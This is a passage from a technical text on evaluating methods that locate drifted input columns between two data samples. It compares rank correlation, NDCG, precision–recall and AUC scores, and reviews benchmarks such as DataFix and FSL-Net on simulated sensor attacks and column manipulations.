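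With so few inputs, it is better to count the possible placements. The two drifted columns can occupy 45 pairs of places, and four of these do at least as well as the example: 1st and 2nd, 1st and 3rd, 1st and 4th, and 2nd and 3rd. A random ranking therefore does at least this well 9% of the time, while the usual approximation, based on the t-distribution, would give 6%. SciPy's *Spearman correlation coefficient*, a tutorial page, warns that the approximation is accurate only for large samples and suggests going through the possible pairings instead.

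For the other two rankings in the table, the chance that a random ranking does at least as well is 10% with one drifted input and 8% with five. So a raw rho of 0.52 is about equally strong evidence against chance in all three tests, although the rankings differ in quality. Dividing by the ceiling makes quality comparable, but it also increases the random variation by different amounts. The standard deviation under random ranking becomes 0.64 with one drifted input, 0.48 with two and 0.38 with five. A benchmark should report the total number of inputs and the number that drifted beside any score.

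Rank correlation can show almost nothing when a test has very few inputs. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that it is undefined for a model with one feature, and with two it only records whether the order stayed the same. A random ordering of two inputs is right half the time. In the breaking-point test, SHAP gave the top rank to the one feature that broke the classifier. This gives a rho of 0.71, the highest possible value when four of the five features are tied, but a random order would reach it one time in five.

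Generating many datasets makes it easier to distinguish a real correlation from chance. Over 25 independent tests with ten inputs each, the standard deviation of the average rho under random ranking falls to 0.07, so an average of 0.52 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Zeros and other ties in the scores

The ceiling applies only if the method gives every input a different score, and some methods give many inputs exactly zero. Decker and colleagues use a baseline that keeps an input's attribution if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds that the input's distribution has changed, and sets it to zero otherwise. Shapley values of the lender's average prediction are also zero for every column except loan size.

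Ties reduce the spread of the ranks, which is in the denominator of rho, so they can raise rho considerably. The table gives the results for the lender's data when the mask marks loan size and the evening column. Tied pairs count as half correct in the AUC.

| Scores | Rho | 2 AUC − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both drifted columns on top, ten different scores | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Both drifted columns on top, the other eight exactly zero | 0.99 | 1.00 |
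| Loan size on top, the other nine exactly zero | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Drifted columns 1st and 4th, ten different scores | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The first two rows could come from the same method. A domain classifier fitted to a finite sample gives the undrifted columns small nonzero weights, and setting those weights to zero would raise its rho from 0.70 to 0.99. The Shapley values in the third row missed one of the two drifted columns but still scored nearly as high as a perfect ranking without ties. Dividing their 0.67 by the ceiling of 0.70 would give 0.96, which is plainly wrong. Tau-b is also 0.67, so its correction for ties does not solve the problem. Computing $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$ directly is safer when scores contain ties.

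Methods that return a set of inputs instead of scores are an extreme case. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) reweights the source rows until the histograms of some candidate columns match those in the target data. It then estimates how far the reweighted data still are from the target, and chooses the smallest set of columns whose result is within 5% of the best. If such a method returned three of the lender's columns, including the two that drifted, its rho would be 0.76, which is higher than the 0.70 of a ranking with no mistakes.

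Rho also depends on how the software handles ties. Some sorting routines break ties by the order of the columns in the table. With nine scores at zero, the evening column could then land anywhere from second place to last, and rho for the Shapley values could be anything from 0 to 0.70. If a test's designer always alters the first few columns, breaking ties this way favors every method that returns zeros. Giving tied scores their average rank avoids this problem.

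If all the scores are equal, rho is undefined and SciPy returns NaN ("not a number"). A benchmark that drops these runs from its averages leaves out cases where a method found nothing. Counting them as 0, the average rho for a random ranking, is fairer. Rho is also undefined when the mask contains only zeros, so it cannot measure how a method behaves when nothing has drifted.

### Signs and repeated runs

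Many attribution scores can be negative. Suppose the drift in loan size raised the lender's average prediction by 3 points, the drift in the evening column lowered it by 2, and the other scores were close to zero. Sorting by the signed score would put the evening column last, and rho against the mask would be 0. Sorting by absolute value would rank both drifted columns above the rest, which matches the mask perfectly. Absolute scores are right for targets such as a mask or an amount of drift, because these have no direction.

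A harm target can have a direction, since some drifts reduce a model's errors. *Why did the Model Fail?* keeps the signs of its attributions, and a value further from zero means a larger contribution to the change in performance. Suppose one drift lowers accuracy by 5 points and another raises it by 2. Ranked by absolute value, both come above an input that had no effect, but someone looking for the harmful drift would want the second one at the bottom. If the ranking uses signs, the target and the scores must follow the same sign convention. If a method explains a rise in error and the target records the change in accuracy, good agreement will appear as a negative correlation.

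The experimenter must also decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging over rows. An input whose drift raises half the predictions by 2 points and lowers the other half by 2 has an average contribution of 0 but an average absolute contribution of 2. Averaging first is appropriate for explaining a change in the average prediction, and taking absolute values first is appropriate for finding inputs whose drift changed individual predictions.

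Methods that rely on random sampling give different scores each time they run. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) rank inputs by their mean score over many runs and then measure how much the inputs' score distributions overlap. They call a ranking k-stable if the top k inputs are all sufficiently separated from one another. In experiments with 50 runs per explanation, inputs near the bottom tended to overlap more than those at the top. This matters little in a test with a mask, where undrifted inputs should fill the bottom of the ranking and can change places without affecting rho, but overlap does matter when a drifted input has a weak signal.

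Averaging the scores across runs and then computing rho can give a different result from averaging each run's rho. Suppose the evening column always comes first and loan size scores 0.3 in each of four runs, but in every run a different pair of undrifted columns jumps to about 0.4 while the rest stay near zero. Each run has a rho of 0.52. The undrifted columns' scores all average about 0.1, so the averaged ranking is perfect, with a rho of 0.70. Someone who runs the method once should expect the lower figure. Neither figure shows how the result would vary with new data, because all four runs used the same two samples.

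### Pearson correlation and NDCG

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. In the example, let the top four scores be 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and the other six fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in equal steps. The Pearson correlation with the mask is then 0.57. If the top score rises from 1.3 to 10, the correlation rises to 0.70, although loan size is still fourth and rho has not changed. Pearson correlation is useful if the target is graded and the scores should be proportional to it. Otherwise, a single large score can dominate the result.

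Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from the evaluation of search engines and gives most weight to the top of the list. Each item has a gain, which measures how relevant it is, and the gain of the item in place $i$ counts less the further down it is:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}.$$

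With the mask as the gains, the example's NDCG is 0.88. A random ranking averages 0.56 and the worst possible ranking scores 0.36, so reporting the chance level matters even more for NDCG than for rho.

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) uses NDCG to raise alarms on deployed models. The system ranks the inputs by their attributions on recent data, uses their attributions on the training data as the gains, and sends an alert if NDCG is below 0.9. Take a model with three inputs whose training attributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two swap places in the recent ranking, NDCG is 0.91 and there is no alert. A complete reversal gives 0.81, which triggers one. NDCG here compares two explanations of the same model, so drift in an input that the model ignores, such as the lender's evening column, leaves the score at 1.

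In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) compare a ranking with known drift, but they rank subgroups of people instead of inputs. They picked a random subgroup of the Adult census data and flipped the income labels of some of its members. Subgroups overlap, so this also changed part of many others, and they measured the true drift in each subgroup as the fraction of its rows that had changed. Their method ranks subgroups by a t-statistic for the change in a model's accuracy. The t-statistic had a Pearson correlation of 0.56 and a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the true fractions.

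NDCG for the same rankings was 0.93, but random rankings scored 0.83, so the method covered only about 60% of the distance from random to perfect. Over the first ten places, it scored 0.71, against 0.15 for random rankings. The full list has about 192,000 subgroups, so the score for the first ten better reflects what a person checking the results by hand would find.

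## Sensitivity and specificity of a ranking

Someone who checks inputs by hand has to stop somewhere in the ranking, and the inputs above that point are flagged. Sensitivity and specificity measure how accurate these flags are, so they depend on the stopping point as well as the order. Both terms come from yes-or-no tests such as medical screening. Drift researchers do not seem to have defined special versions for rankings, but the textbook definitions apply once the ranking has a stopping point.

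### The four counts

Each input falls into one of four groups:

- True positives (TP) drifted and have a flag.
- False positives (FP) did not drift but have a flag.
- False negatives (FN) drifted but have no flag.
- True negatives (TN) did not drift and have no flag.

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP},$$

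$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall", and many report the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, so it is high only if both are high. It leaves out true negatives, so a large number of easy undrifted inputs cannot inflate it.

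The false discovery proportion is the share of flags that are wrong, or zero if there are no flags. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over repeated samples of data.

The table applies the definitions to the ranking of the lender's ten columns in which the two drifted columns come first and fourth.

| Columns flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
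| Top 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Top 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Top 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Top 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Flagging two columns, the true number, gives a lower F1 than flagging one or four.

Sensitivity means little on its own, because a method that flags every input finds all the drifted ones. Amoukou and colleagues report sensitivity as a detection rate for the features responsible for a shift, and this rate does not fall when a method selects too many features. They also report the correlation between the selected features and the true ones, to allow for correlated features.

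A benchmark with several datasets must also either pool the counts or average the scores. Suppose a method raises one correct flag on one dataset and nine flags on another, of which one is correct. Its precision is 0.20 with pooled counts and 0.56 with averaged precisions. Kulinski and colleagues pool the counts. Pooling also works when some runs produce no flags and so have undefined precision.

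### Flagging the top k

The simplest rule is to flag the $k$ inputs with the highest scores. In a test, the experimenter knows how many of the $d$ inputs drifted and can set $k$ to that number. If the sensitivity is $s$, then $sk$ of the flags are correct and the other $k(1-s)$ fall on the $d-k$ undrifted inputs. Therefore

$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{k(1-s)}{d-k}.$$

Every miss produces one false flag, so sensitivity, precision and F1 are equal. Specificity follows from them, so it adds no information, and it can make a bad method look good. With 5 drifted inputs in 100, a method that finds none of them still has a specificity of $1 - 5/95 = 0.947$. A random ranking averages 0.950 and a perfect one scores 1.

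*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares explanations of individual predictions on data without drift. It reports both Spearman's rho and precision among the top $k$ inputs, with $k$ known. On a linear task, the paper's own method had a rho of 0.707, against 0.696 for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. This difference was smaller than the spread that the paper reports for either method. LIME had the higher top-$k$ precision, at 0.915. The two measures can rank methods differently because top-$k$ precision ignores the order within the top $k$ and below it, while rho depends on the whole list. The paper also reports the share of attribution that falls on noise features, a measure that needs no cut-off.

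In simulations by Kulinski and colleagues, an intruder attacks three of 25 sensors. When a separate test detects a shift in the network, the method flags the three sensors with the highest scores, so each run yields either three flags or none. In one network, with windows of 1,000 samples, sensitivity was 0.90 but precision was only 0.57. The shift test detected every attack, but 37% of its alarms came when no sensor was under attack, and each of those added three false flags. Without these false alarms, precision would also have been 0.90.

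Kulinski and colleagues describe $k$ as the number of sensors an operator has the budget to check. This is a realistic way to choose $k$, but the budget would rarely match the number of attacked sensors. If 5 inputs have drifted, a user who flags 10 cannot have a precision above 0.5, and one who flags 2 cannot have a sensitivity above 0.4. When nothing has drifted, all $k$ flags are wrong.

### Score thresholds and significance tests

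A threshold lets the number of flags vary with the data, but it has to suit the scores. The importances from a set of decision trees usually add up to 1, so their average is $1/d$ whether or not anything has drifted. A rule that flags every input above the average would nearly always flag something.

DataFix, the method in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, avoids this by making the threshold depend on the size of the drift:

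1. Train a domain classifier and use its accuracy to estimate the total variation distance between the two samples, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
2. Go down the ranking until the importances add up to a chosen fraction of that distance, and flag the inputs passed on the way whose importance exceeds $1/d$.
3. Remove the flagged columns and start again with a new classifier. Stop when the distance is 0.02 or less, when half the columns are gone, or when a round produces no flags.
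4. Find the point after which removing more columns hardly reduced the distance, and withdraw the flags raised after it.

On the lender's data, the best classifier is right 68% of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.36. With a fraction of 0.1, DataFix should flag one of the two drifted columns and measure a distance of 0.30 on the other nine. It should then flag the second drifted column and stop, because the remaining distance is close to zero. It would thus flag the right number of columns without needing that number as an input. On one of the paper's datasets, however, fractions above 0.1 reduced computing time but also led DataFix to flag some unaltered inputs.

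A significance test sets the threshold on each input's p-value, the probability of a score at least as high if the input had not drifted. Suppose the lender's top four columns have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.025 and 0.039, and the rest are above 0.2. A threshold of 0.05 would flag those four. But with ten independent columns and no drift, the same threshold would raise at least one false flag 40% of the time.

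The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold here to 0.005. Only the top column remains flagged. The correction limits the chance of even one false flag to 5%, but considerably reduces sensitivity. Kulinski and colleagues use it to decide whether any sensor is under attack, but not to choose which sensors to flag.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with a limit of $iq/d$, where $q$ is the rate the analyst accepts, and flags every input up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. With $q = 0.1$, the limits for the lender's top four columns are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the procedure flags all four. If only the first and fourth had drifted, half the flags would be wrong. This can happen with a false discovery rate of 10%, because the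 rate is an average over datasets and the share of wrong flags in any one of them can be much higher. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. Lyu and colleagues control the rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the inputs.

Corrections matter most when there are many candidates. Giobergia and colleagues test all of their roughly 192,000 census subgroups at once. The usual t-statistic threshold of 1.96 would flag about 9,600 subgroups even if nothing had drifted. They use a threshold of 5, which reduces the expected number of false flags to about 0.1 if the statistic is roughly normal.

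### When few inputs have drifted

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many inputs drifted, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 10 of 500 inputs drifted, and a method has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. On average, it flags 9 of the drifted inputs and 24.5 of the other 490, so only about 27% of its flags are correct.

If 100 of the 500 inputs had drifted, the same two rates would give 90 correct flags and 20 false ones, so 82% of the flags would be correct. Lyu and colleagues use this larger share, 20%, in their synthetic tests, which have up to 500 features. They report sensitivity at a false positive rate of 5%, which is the same specificity of 0.95. In another test, built on hospital records, their best method found over half of the shifted features from 100 target rows and over 85% from 500. These figures describe the method's power well, but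 a user with only a handful of shifted features can expect many more false flags for each correct one.

If 10 of 500 inputs have drifted, a method with a sensitivity of 0.9 correctly flags nine of them. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it can raise only one false flag. That requires a specificity of 0.998, so a benchmark that rounds specificity to two decimal places hides important differences between methods.

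The same arithmetic applies to detecting whether a period of time contains drift. Giobergia and colleagues tested whether their method detected any drift, using equal numbers of runs with and without it. On the census data, the method's sensitivity was 0.854 and its false positive rate was 0.016, so about 98% of alarms would be correct. If only one run in a hundred contained drift, 35% of alarms would be correct.

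F1 also depends on the share of drifted inputs. Flagging every input gives an F1 of 0.10 if 5% of them drifted and 0.40 if 25% did. The DataFix tests alter 5%, 10% or 25% of the columns and average F1 over the three, so the average partly reflects how easy each setting is. Comparing methods on the same datasets is still fair, but the absolute F1 is hard to interpret.

### AUC and precision–recall curves

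Moving the line down the ranking one input at a time gives a sensitivity and a false positive rate at each position. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and AUC is the area under it. For the lender's ranking, sensitivity is 0.5 until the false positive rate reaches 0.25, and then it is 1. The area is $0.5 \times 0.25 + 1 \times 0.75 = 0.875$, which equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

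A method that returns a set of inputs has only one point on this curve. If tied pairs count as half correct, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. A set with no wrong inputs that contains three of the five drifted ones scores 0.80. A ranking with the same three inputs at the top scores 1 if the other two come next. Comparing sets with rankings by AUC therefore puts the sets at a disadvantage.

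AUC gives the same weight to a mistake at the top of the list as to one further down. Suppose again that 10 of 500 inputs drifted. Method A ranks 24 undrifted inputs first and then all ten drifted ones. Method B ranks nine drifted inputs first but puts the tenth at rank 250. Each method gets 240 of the 4,900 pairs wrong, so both have an AUC of 0.951 and the same rho.

A precision–recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, shows the difference clearly. Method B's precision stays at 1 through the first nine of the ten drifted inputs, while method A's never exceeds 0.29. The curve is often summarized by average precision, the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the drifted inputs. Average precision is 0.18 for A, 0.90 for B, and about 0.03 for a random ranking.

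Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 5% puts A and B in the opposite order. At that rate, which allows 24 false flags, A flags all ten drifted inputs and B flags nine. Someone with time to check 34 inputs would do slightly better with A, but someone with time to check only ten would find nine drifted inputs with B and none with A.

Precision–recall curves are more informative than AUC when drifted inputs are rare and the user looks only at the top of the list. If about half the inputs drifted, the two usually lead to similar conclusions. AUC has the advantage that a random ranking scores 0.5 on average in every test, while the average precision expected by chance depends on the share of drifted inputs.

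### Thresholds for users who do not know k

Setting $k$ to the true number tests only the order of the inputs. Users must also decide whether anything has drifted and where in the ranking the drifted inputs end, and a method that orders inputs well may have no reliable way to decide either. Kulinski and colleagues leave estimating the number of attacked sensors to future work. The DataFix experiments treat the number of drifted inputs as unknown, but in an extra set of runs, four rival methods were given it. DataFix still had a higher overall F1 without the number than those four had with it. That is stronger evidence for practical use than a win at a known $k$, although the experimenters tuned all the methods on simulated data where they knew which inputs had drifted.

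A user seldom has examples of drifted inputs but may well have data from a period without drift. These data are enough to set a threshold:

1. Draw two samples from the drift-free period, as large as the source and target data will be.
2. Run the attribution method as though one sample were the source and the other the target, and record the score of every input.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the threshold at a high percentile of the recorded scores.

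Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of all the scores gives a specificity of about 0.95, or 25 false flags per comparison with 500 inputs. A stricter threshold is the 95th percentile of the highest scores from each repetition, so that only one drift-free comparison in twenty produces any flag. If some inputs have noisier scores than others, each input needs its own threshold or a score divided by its usual spread. These specificities apply only when nothing has drifted, because drift in one input can raise the scores of inputs correlated with it.

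The drift-free samples must also vary as much as normal data do over time. Kulinski and colleagues first set their threshold by mixing the two samples being compared and redrawing from the mixture. On sensor readings from a study of household energy use, kept in their original order, this method raised an alarm in every run. Its sensitivity was therefore 100% and its specificity zero, and its precision was 50% because half the runs contained an attack. When they set the threshold from unbroken stretches of clean data instead, to allow for normal changes over time, sensitivity fell to 9% and five out of six alarms were still false. When they shuffled the readings in time, which removes the natural drift, the same procedure had a sensitivity of 96% and a precision of 75%. The low sensitivity on the ordered data suggests that the attacks were no larger than the normal changes, in which case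 no threshold would separate the two well.

The experimenter has to add known drift to measure how many drifted inputs a threshold will miss, because drift-free data contain no drifted inputs. Giobergia and colleagues ran their method on data with and without added drift and looked for the threshold that maximized Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The best threshold stayed near 5 as long as the drifting subgroup made up less than 10% of the data. Youden's J gives the two rates equal weight, which suits their balanced set of runs, but it can be a poor guide for choosing inputs. If 10 of 500 inputs have drifted, finding one more of them raises J by 0.1, as much as avoiding 49 false flags.

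### Choosing a score

If a benchmark publishes each ranking with the drift mask, readers can compute the scores they need. If it can report only one or two scores, the choice depends on what users will do with the flagged inputs.

| Practical question | Score to report |
|---|---|
| Does the method generally rank drifted inputs above undrifted ones? | AUC |
| An engineer can check ten inputs. How many of the drifted ones will that find? | Sensitivity in the top ten, whatever the true number |
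| How much of the checking will be wasted? | Precision, at a realistic share of drifted inputs |
| Which method is better if the engineer may stop at any point near the top? | Precision–recall curve or average precision |
| Can software remove or repair flagged columns without a person looking? | False discovery rate, with the threshold set in advance |
| How often will a quiet period raise a flag? | Share of drift-free runs with at least one flag |
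| Which of two methods returns the better set, if a miss and a false flag cost the same? | F1, without giving either method the true number |

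## Tests in which chosen columns are altered

A researcher can test whether a method finds changed inputs by taking two samples from one source and altering some columns in the second. The drift mask has a one for every altered column. This design needs no prediction model or labels, because the only question is which inputs changed. The results depend heavily on the type of alteration. Some alterations are visible in a histogram of the altered column, while others change only how that column relates to the other columns.

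### Sensors that replay old readings

Kulinski and colleagues designed an attack that leaves every histogram as it was. To imitate an intruder who replays old readings, they shuffle one sensor's column, which gives the target distribution

$$q(x) = p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j}).$$

Each shuffled reading is still genuine, but it no longer matches the other readings in its row. If the intruder controls several sensors, the experimenters shuffle those sensors' columns together, so their readings still agree with one another.

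The simulations have 25 sensors in four kinds of network: one that links every pair, a ring, a grid and one with random links. The strength of the links depends on the mutual information between the middle sensor and the other 24, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.2. If the readings were normally distributed, a value of 0.2 in natural units would mean that the other sensors explain about a third of the middle sensor's variance, and 0.01 would mean 2%. The simulated readings follow a U-shaped distribution, so methods that assume normal data have no advantage.

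Half of the runs contained an attack on one sensor. Kulinski and colleagues compared four methods:

- The single-column method compares each sensor's old and new readings with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
- The nearest-neighbour method finds rows in which the other 24 sensors have similar readings, and compares the sensor's old and new values within those rows.
- The normal-model method fits a multivariate normal distribution to each sample and compares the conditional distributions that follow from the two fits.
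- The gradient method uses the same two fits but compares the slopes of their log densities.

A method succeeded only if it raised an alarm and picked the right sensor. The table gives sensitivity and then precision, averaged over the four networks.

| Mutual information | Gradient | Normal model | Nearest neighbour | Single column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.87, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.65 | 0.00, 0.00 |
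| 0.1 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.73, 0.92 | 0.70, 0.61 | 0.00, 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.55, 0.87 | 0.46, 0.86 | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.00, 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.13, 0.61 | 0.10, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.48 | 0.00, 0.25 |

The single-column method found almost nothing, however strong the links were. More data would not have helped, because shuffling a column changes only the order of its values. The gradient method did best except when the links were weakest. In that case, the nearest-neighbour method found more of the attacked sensors, but over half of its alarms were false.

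The gradient method's statistic for sensor $j$ is

$$\gamma_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x) - \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log q(x)\right)^2\right],$$

averaged over rows from both samples. The joint density $p(x)$ is the conditional density $p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$ times a factor that does not involve $x_j$. Both densities therefore have the same log slope in the direction of $x_j$, and the statistic measures conditional drift. A single gradient calculation gives the slopes for all 25 sensors. A test took 0.04 seconds, against 1.4 seconds for the normal-model method.

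For example, suppose three instruments on a cylinder of gas give standard normal readings with a pairwise correlation of 0.8. If a logging error scrambles one column, that column scores about 8.5 and the other two score 2.4 each. The working instruments score above zero because their relation to the scrambled one has changed. With only two instruments, as in Case C, both would score 4.9.

Attacks on three sensors at once were harder to locate, even though Kulinski and colleagues gave the method the number of sensors to flag. At a mutual information of 0.2, the gradient method had a sensitivity of about 0.8 and a precision of just over 0.7 on the three regular networks. On the random network, sensitivity was 0.50 and precision was 0.44. One likely reason is that each pair of sensors in the random network had only a 10% chance of a link, so on average about two of the 25 sensors had no links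 at all. Shuffling an unlinked sensor leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so no method could find it except by luck, but the drift mask still marks it as drifted.

Kulinski and colleagues also attacked single columns in real data, including readings from eight gas sensors. After they shuffled the rows to remove natural drift, a version of the gradient method with a more flexible density model detected every attack, and 98% of its alarms were correct. It identified the attacked sensor about 70% of the time. With the rows in their original order, it detected fewer than 5% of the attacks on the sensor data and none of those on data for daily COVID-19 deaths in ten parts of the United States.

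### Ten ways to alter a column

Shuffling a column simulates only one kind of fault. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, the paper that introduced DataFix, tests ten ways of altering columns. Its 12 datasets have between 8 and 198,473 columns and include images, sensor readings, health records and DNA. The researchers scaled every column to between 0 and 1, split the rows at random into two halves, and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the columns in one half.

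| Type | Change to the chosen columns | Data | Does each column's own distribution change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replace each value with a random number from 0 to 1 | Continuous | Yes, unless it was already uniform |
| 2 | Replace $x$ with $1-x$ | Both | Yes, unless it is symmetric about 0.5 |
| 3 | Shuffle each column separately | Both | No |
| 4 | Add or subtract 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 at random | Continuous | Slightly |
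| 5 | Round to 0 or 1 | Continuous | Yes, unless the values were already close to 0 or 1 |
| 6 | Flip values with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | Categorical | Yes, unless both values are equally common |
| 7 | Pass the values through a neural network | Both | Yes |
| 8 | Shuffle all the chosen columns together | Both | No |
| 9 | Replace values with nearest-neighbour predictions | Continuous | Usually |
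| 10 | The same, using a classifier | Categorical | Usually |

The same manipulation can be obvious in one column and invisible in another. Flipping a fifth of the values in a yes-or-no column raises the share of "yes" from 10% to 26%, but leaves a share of 50% unchanged. Type 4 at its weakest would raise a standard deviation of 0.2 by only 0.5%, which few tests would detect. But in a column with only a few distinct values, it creates new values that a decision tree can easily pick out.

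Types 9 and 10 simulate a data pipeline that fills in missing values. On the original two-instrument cylinder, the best prediction of temperature from pressure is $0.8x_2$. Replacing the temperature column with these predictions lowers its variance from 1 to 0.64 and raises its correlation with pressure from 0.8 to 1. If the other columns determine the altered one almost exactly, the predictions are close to the true values and there is little drift to find.

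DataFix repeatedly removes the columns that matter most to a domain classifier. In the example with three instruments, a flexible classifier can detect the scrambled instrument only by comparing its readings with those of the working ones, so all three appear important. Once DataFix has removed the scrambled column, the other two show no drift and the process can stop.

The experimenters compared DataFix with eight other methods. Four came from Kulinski and colleagues. Two others score each column separately, one with mutual information and the other, SelectKBest, with standard statistical tests. The last two, MRMR and Fast-CMIM, choose columns one at a time, selecting for information about a row's origin that the columns already chosen do not provide.

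DataFix had the highest F1 for every manipulation except type 10, where SelectKBest did better. MRMR and Fast-CMIM, which build up their selection one column at a time, did well on alterations that changed a column's own distribution. They failed completely on types 3 and 8, which shuffled columns, because no single shuffled column gives any information about a row's origin. DataFix and the conditional tests could find the shuffled columns.

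Some methods could not process the largest tables within the 30-hour limit, so the experimenters reported medians over the datasets. These medians may overstate a slow method's performance if it completed only the smaller and easier tables. DataFix still outperformed the other methods.

The drift masks in these tests can also mark columns that no method could identify as drifting. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has 784 columns, one for each pixel, and the corner pixels are blank in every image. Shuffling a blank column has no effect, although negating it changes it completely.

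### Where DataFix is weaker

The experimenters also generated 15 datasets from known distributions, each with 1,000 columns, of which 200 were altered. In 11 of them, each altered column had a new mean or spread. In the other four, only correlations changed, and DataFix had lower F1 scores on three of these than on the other datasets. The gradient methods of Kulinski and colleagues did better than DataFix on two of those three when the number of altered columns was known, but did poorly when it was not.

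The lowest F1 came from the dataset corresponding to type 8. In this dataset, the altered columns keep their relations to one another, as do the unaltered columns, and only the relations between the two groups disappear. Removing either group would eliminate the drift. If the groups were the same size, no method could determine which had changed. DataFix therefore assumes that fewer than half of the columns are altered, and stops when it has removed half.

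Its use of decision trees may also contribute. A tree splits the data on one column at a time, so when only correlations have changed, it cannot start to separate old rows from new ones until it splits on a second, related column. Linear classifiers would not help, since they cannot detect a pure change in correlation at all. The experimenters tried several kinds of classifier in DataFix, and the tree-based ones clearly did better than the linear ones overall.

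DataFix found types 3 and 8 well in the real datasets, perhaps because columns such as neighbouring pixels predict each other closely. A dark pixel surrounded by white ones stands out. If each column has only weak relations to many others, shuffling it leaves much less evidence of the change.

### A network trained to recognise drift

DataFix trains new classifiers for every pair of samples, which took up to 13 hours on the health records. In *Feature Shift Localization Network*, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network, FSL-Net, to find the altered columns in a single pass. Three of the four researchers had also worked on DataFix.

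FSL-Net summarises each sample by calculating the mean, standard deviation, median, histogram and a few similar statistics for every column. Two learned components add information about how columns vary together. The network takes the squared differences between the two summaries, and a final component turns these into a probability that each column has drifted. It flags every column with a probability above 0.5, so it does not need the number of changed columns as an input.

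Barrabés and colleagues trained their network on 1,350 datasets, most of them real tables from the OpenML repository. In each training step, they drew between 8 and 256 columns, altered up to a quarter of them, and chose manipulations more often if the network was still bad at finding them. The final training run lasted up to seven days. Users can then apply the network to new tables without further training.

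On the DataFix benchmark, FSL-Net had a mean F1 of 0.894, which Barrabés and colleagues describe as comparable to DataFix. FSL-Net was about 36 times faster than DataFix on average and 136 times faster on the health records, which it processed in two minutes. It was also more accurate than DataFix on the health records and on both DNA datasets. On two further image datasets, FSL-Net scored 0.957 to DataFix's 0.891 on CIFAR10, and 0.972 to DataFix's 0.981 on COIL-100.

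The test datasets were new to the network, and Barrabés and colleagues also used different manipulations for training and testing. But several of these are close relatives:

| Test manipulation | Closest training manipulation |
|---|---|
| 2: replace $x$ with $1-x$ | Mix $x$ and $1-x$ in random proportions |
| 3: shuffle columns separately | Redraw each column separately from the source data |
| 4: add or subtract a fixed amount | Add normally distributed noise |
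| 7: pass through one kind of neural network | Pass through another kind |
| 8: shuffle columns together | Redraw the columns together from the source data |
| 9 and 10: nearest-neighbour predictions | The same, with various numbers of neighbours |

Only types 1, 5 and 6 have no such obvious counterpart, and all three usually change a column's own distribution, which makes them fairly easy to find. The results therefore show that FSL-Net can handle new tables and new variants of familiar alterations, but they are weaker evidence that it would detect an entirely new kind of fault, especially one that affects only correlations.

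Whether FSL-Net had trained on similar manipulations does not explain where it failed. It did worse than DataFix on types 4 and 9, although it had trained on manipulations similar to both. According to Barrabés and colleagues, these alterations were too small for FSL-Net to locate, and a probability threshold below 0.5 might help. A lower threshold would also produce more false flags. FSL-Net did better than DataFix on type 10, which was the hardest type for DataFix.

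How well FSL-Net finds altered columns depends on the data. In individual MNIST examples, it easily found pixels with random values (type 1) but was less consistent with rounded ones (type 5), because rounded pixels often blend into the shape of the digit.

The order of the columns may also matter. The components that detect relations between columns use windows of at most 75 neighbouring columns. In an MNIST image, which is 28 pixels wide, a window of that size includes the pixels directly above and below the middle one. In a business table with a thousand columns, closely related columns may be too far apart to share a window. Barrabés and colleagues shuffled the columns during training so that the network would not rely on their order, but they describe its independence of order as only approximate.

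### Dividing a Wasserstein distance among the inputs

Another approach is to measure the distance between the two samples and divide it among the inputs. The Wasserstein distance is based on optimal transport, which pairs old rows with new ones so that the paired rows are as close as possible overall. *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) presents WaX, a method that attributes this distance to individual columns.

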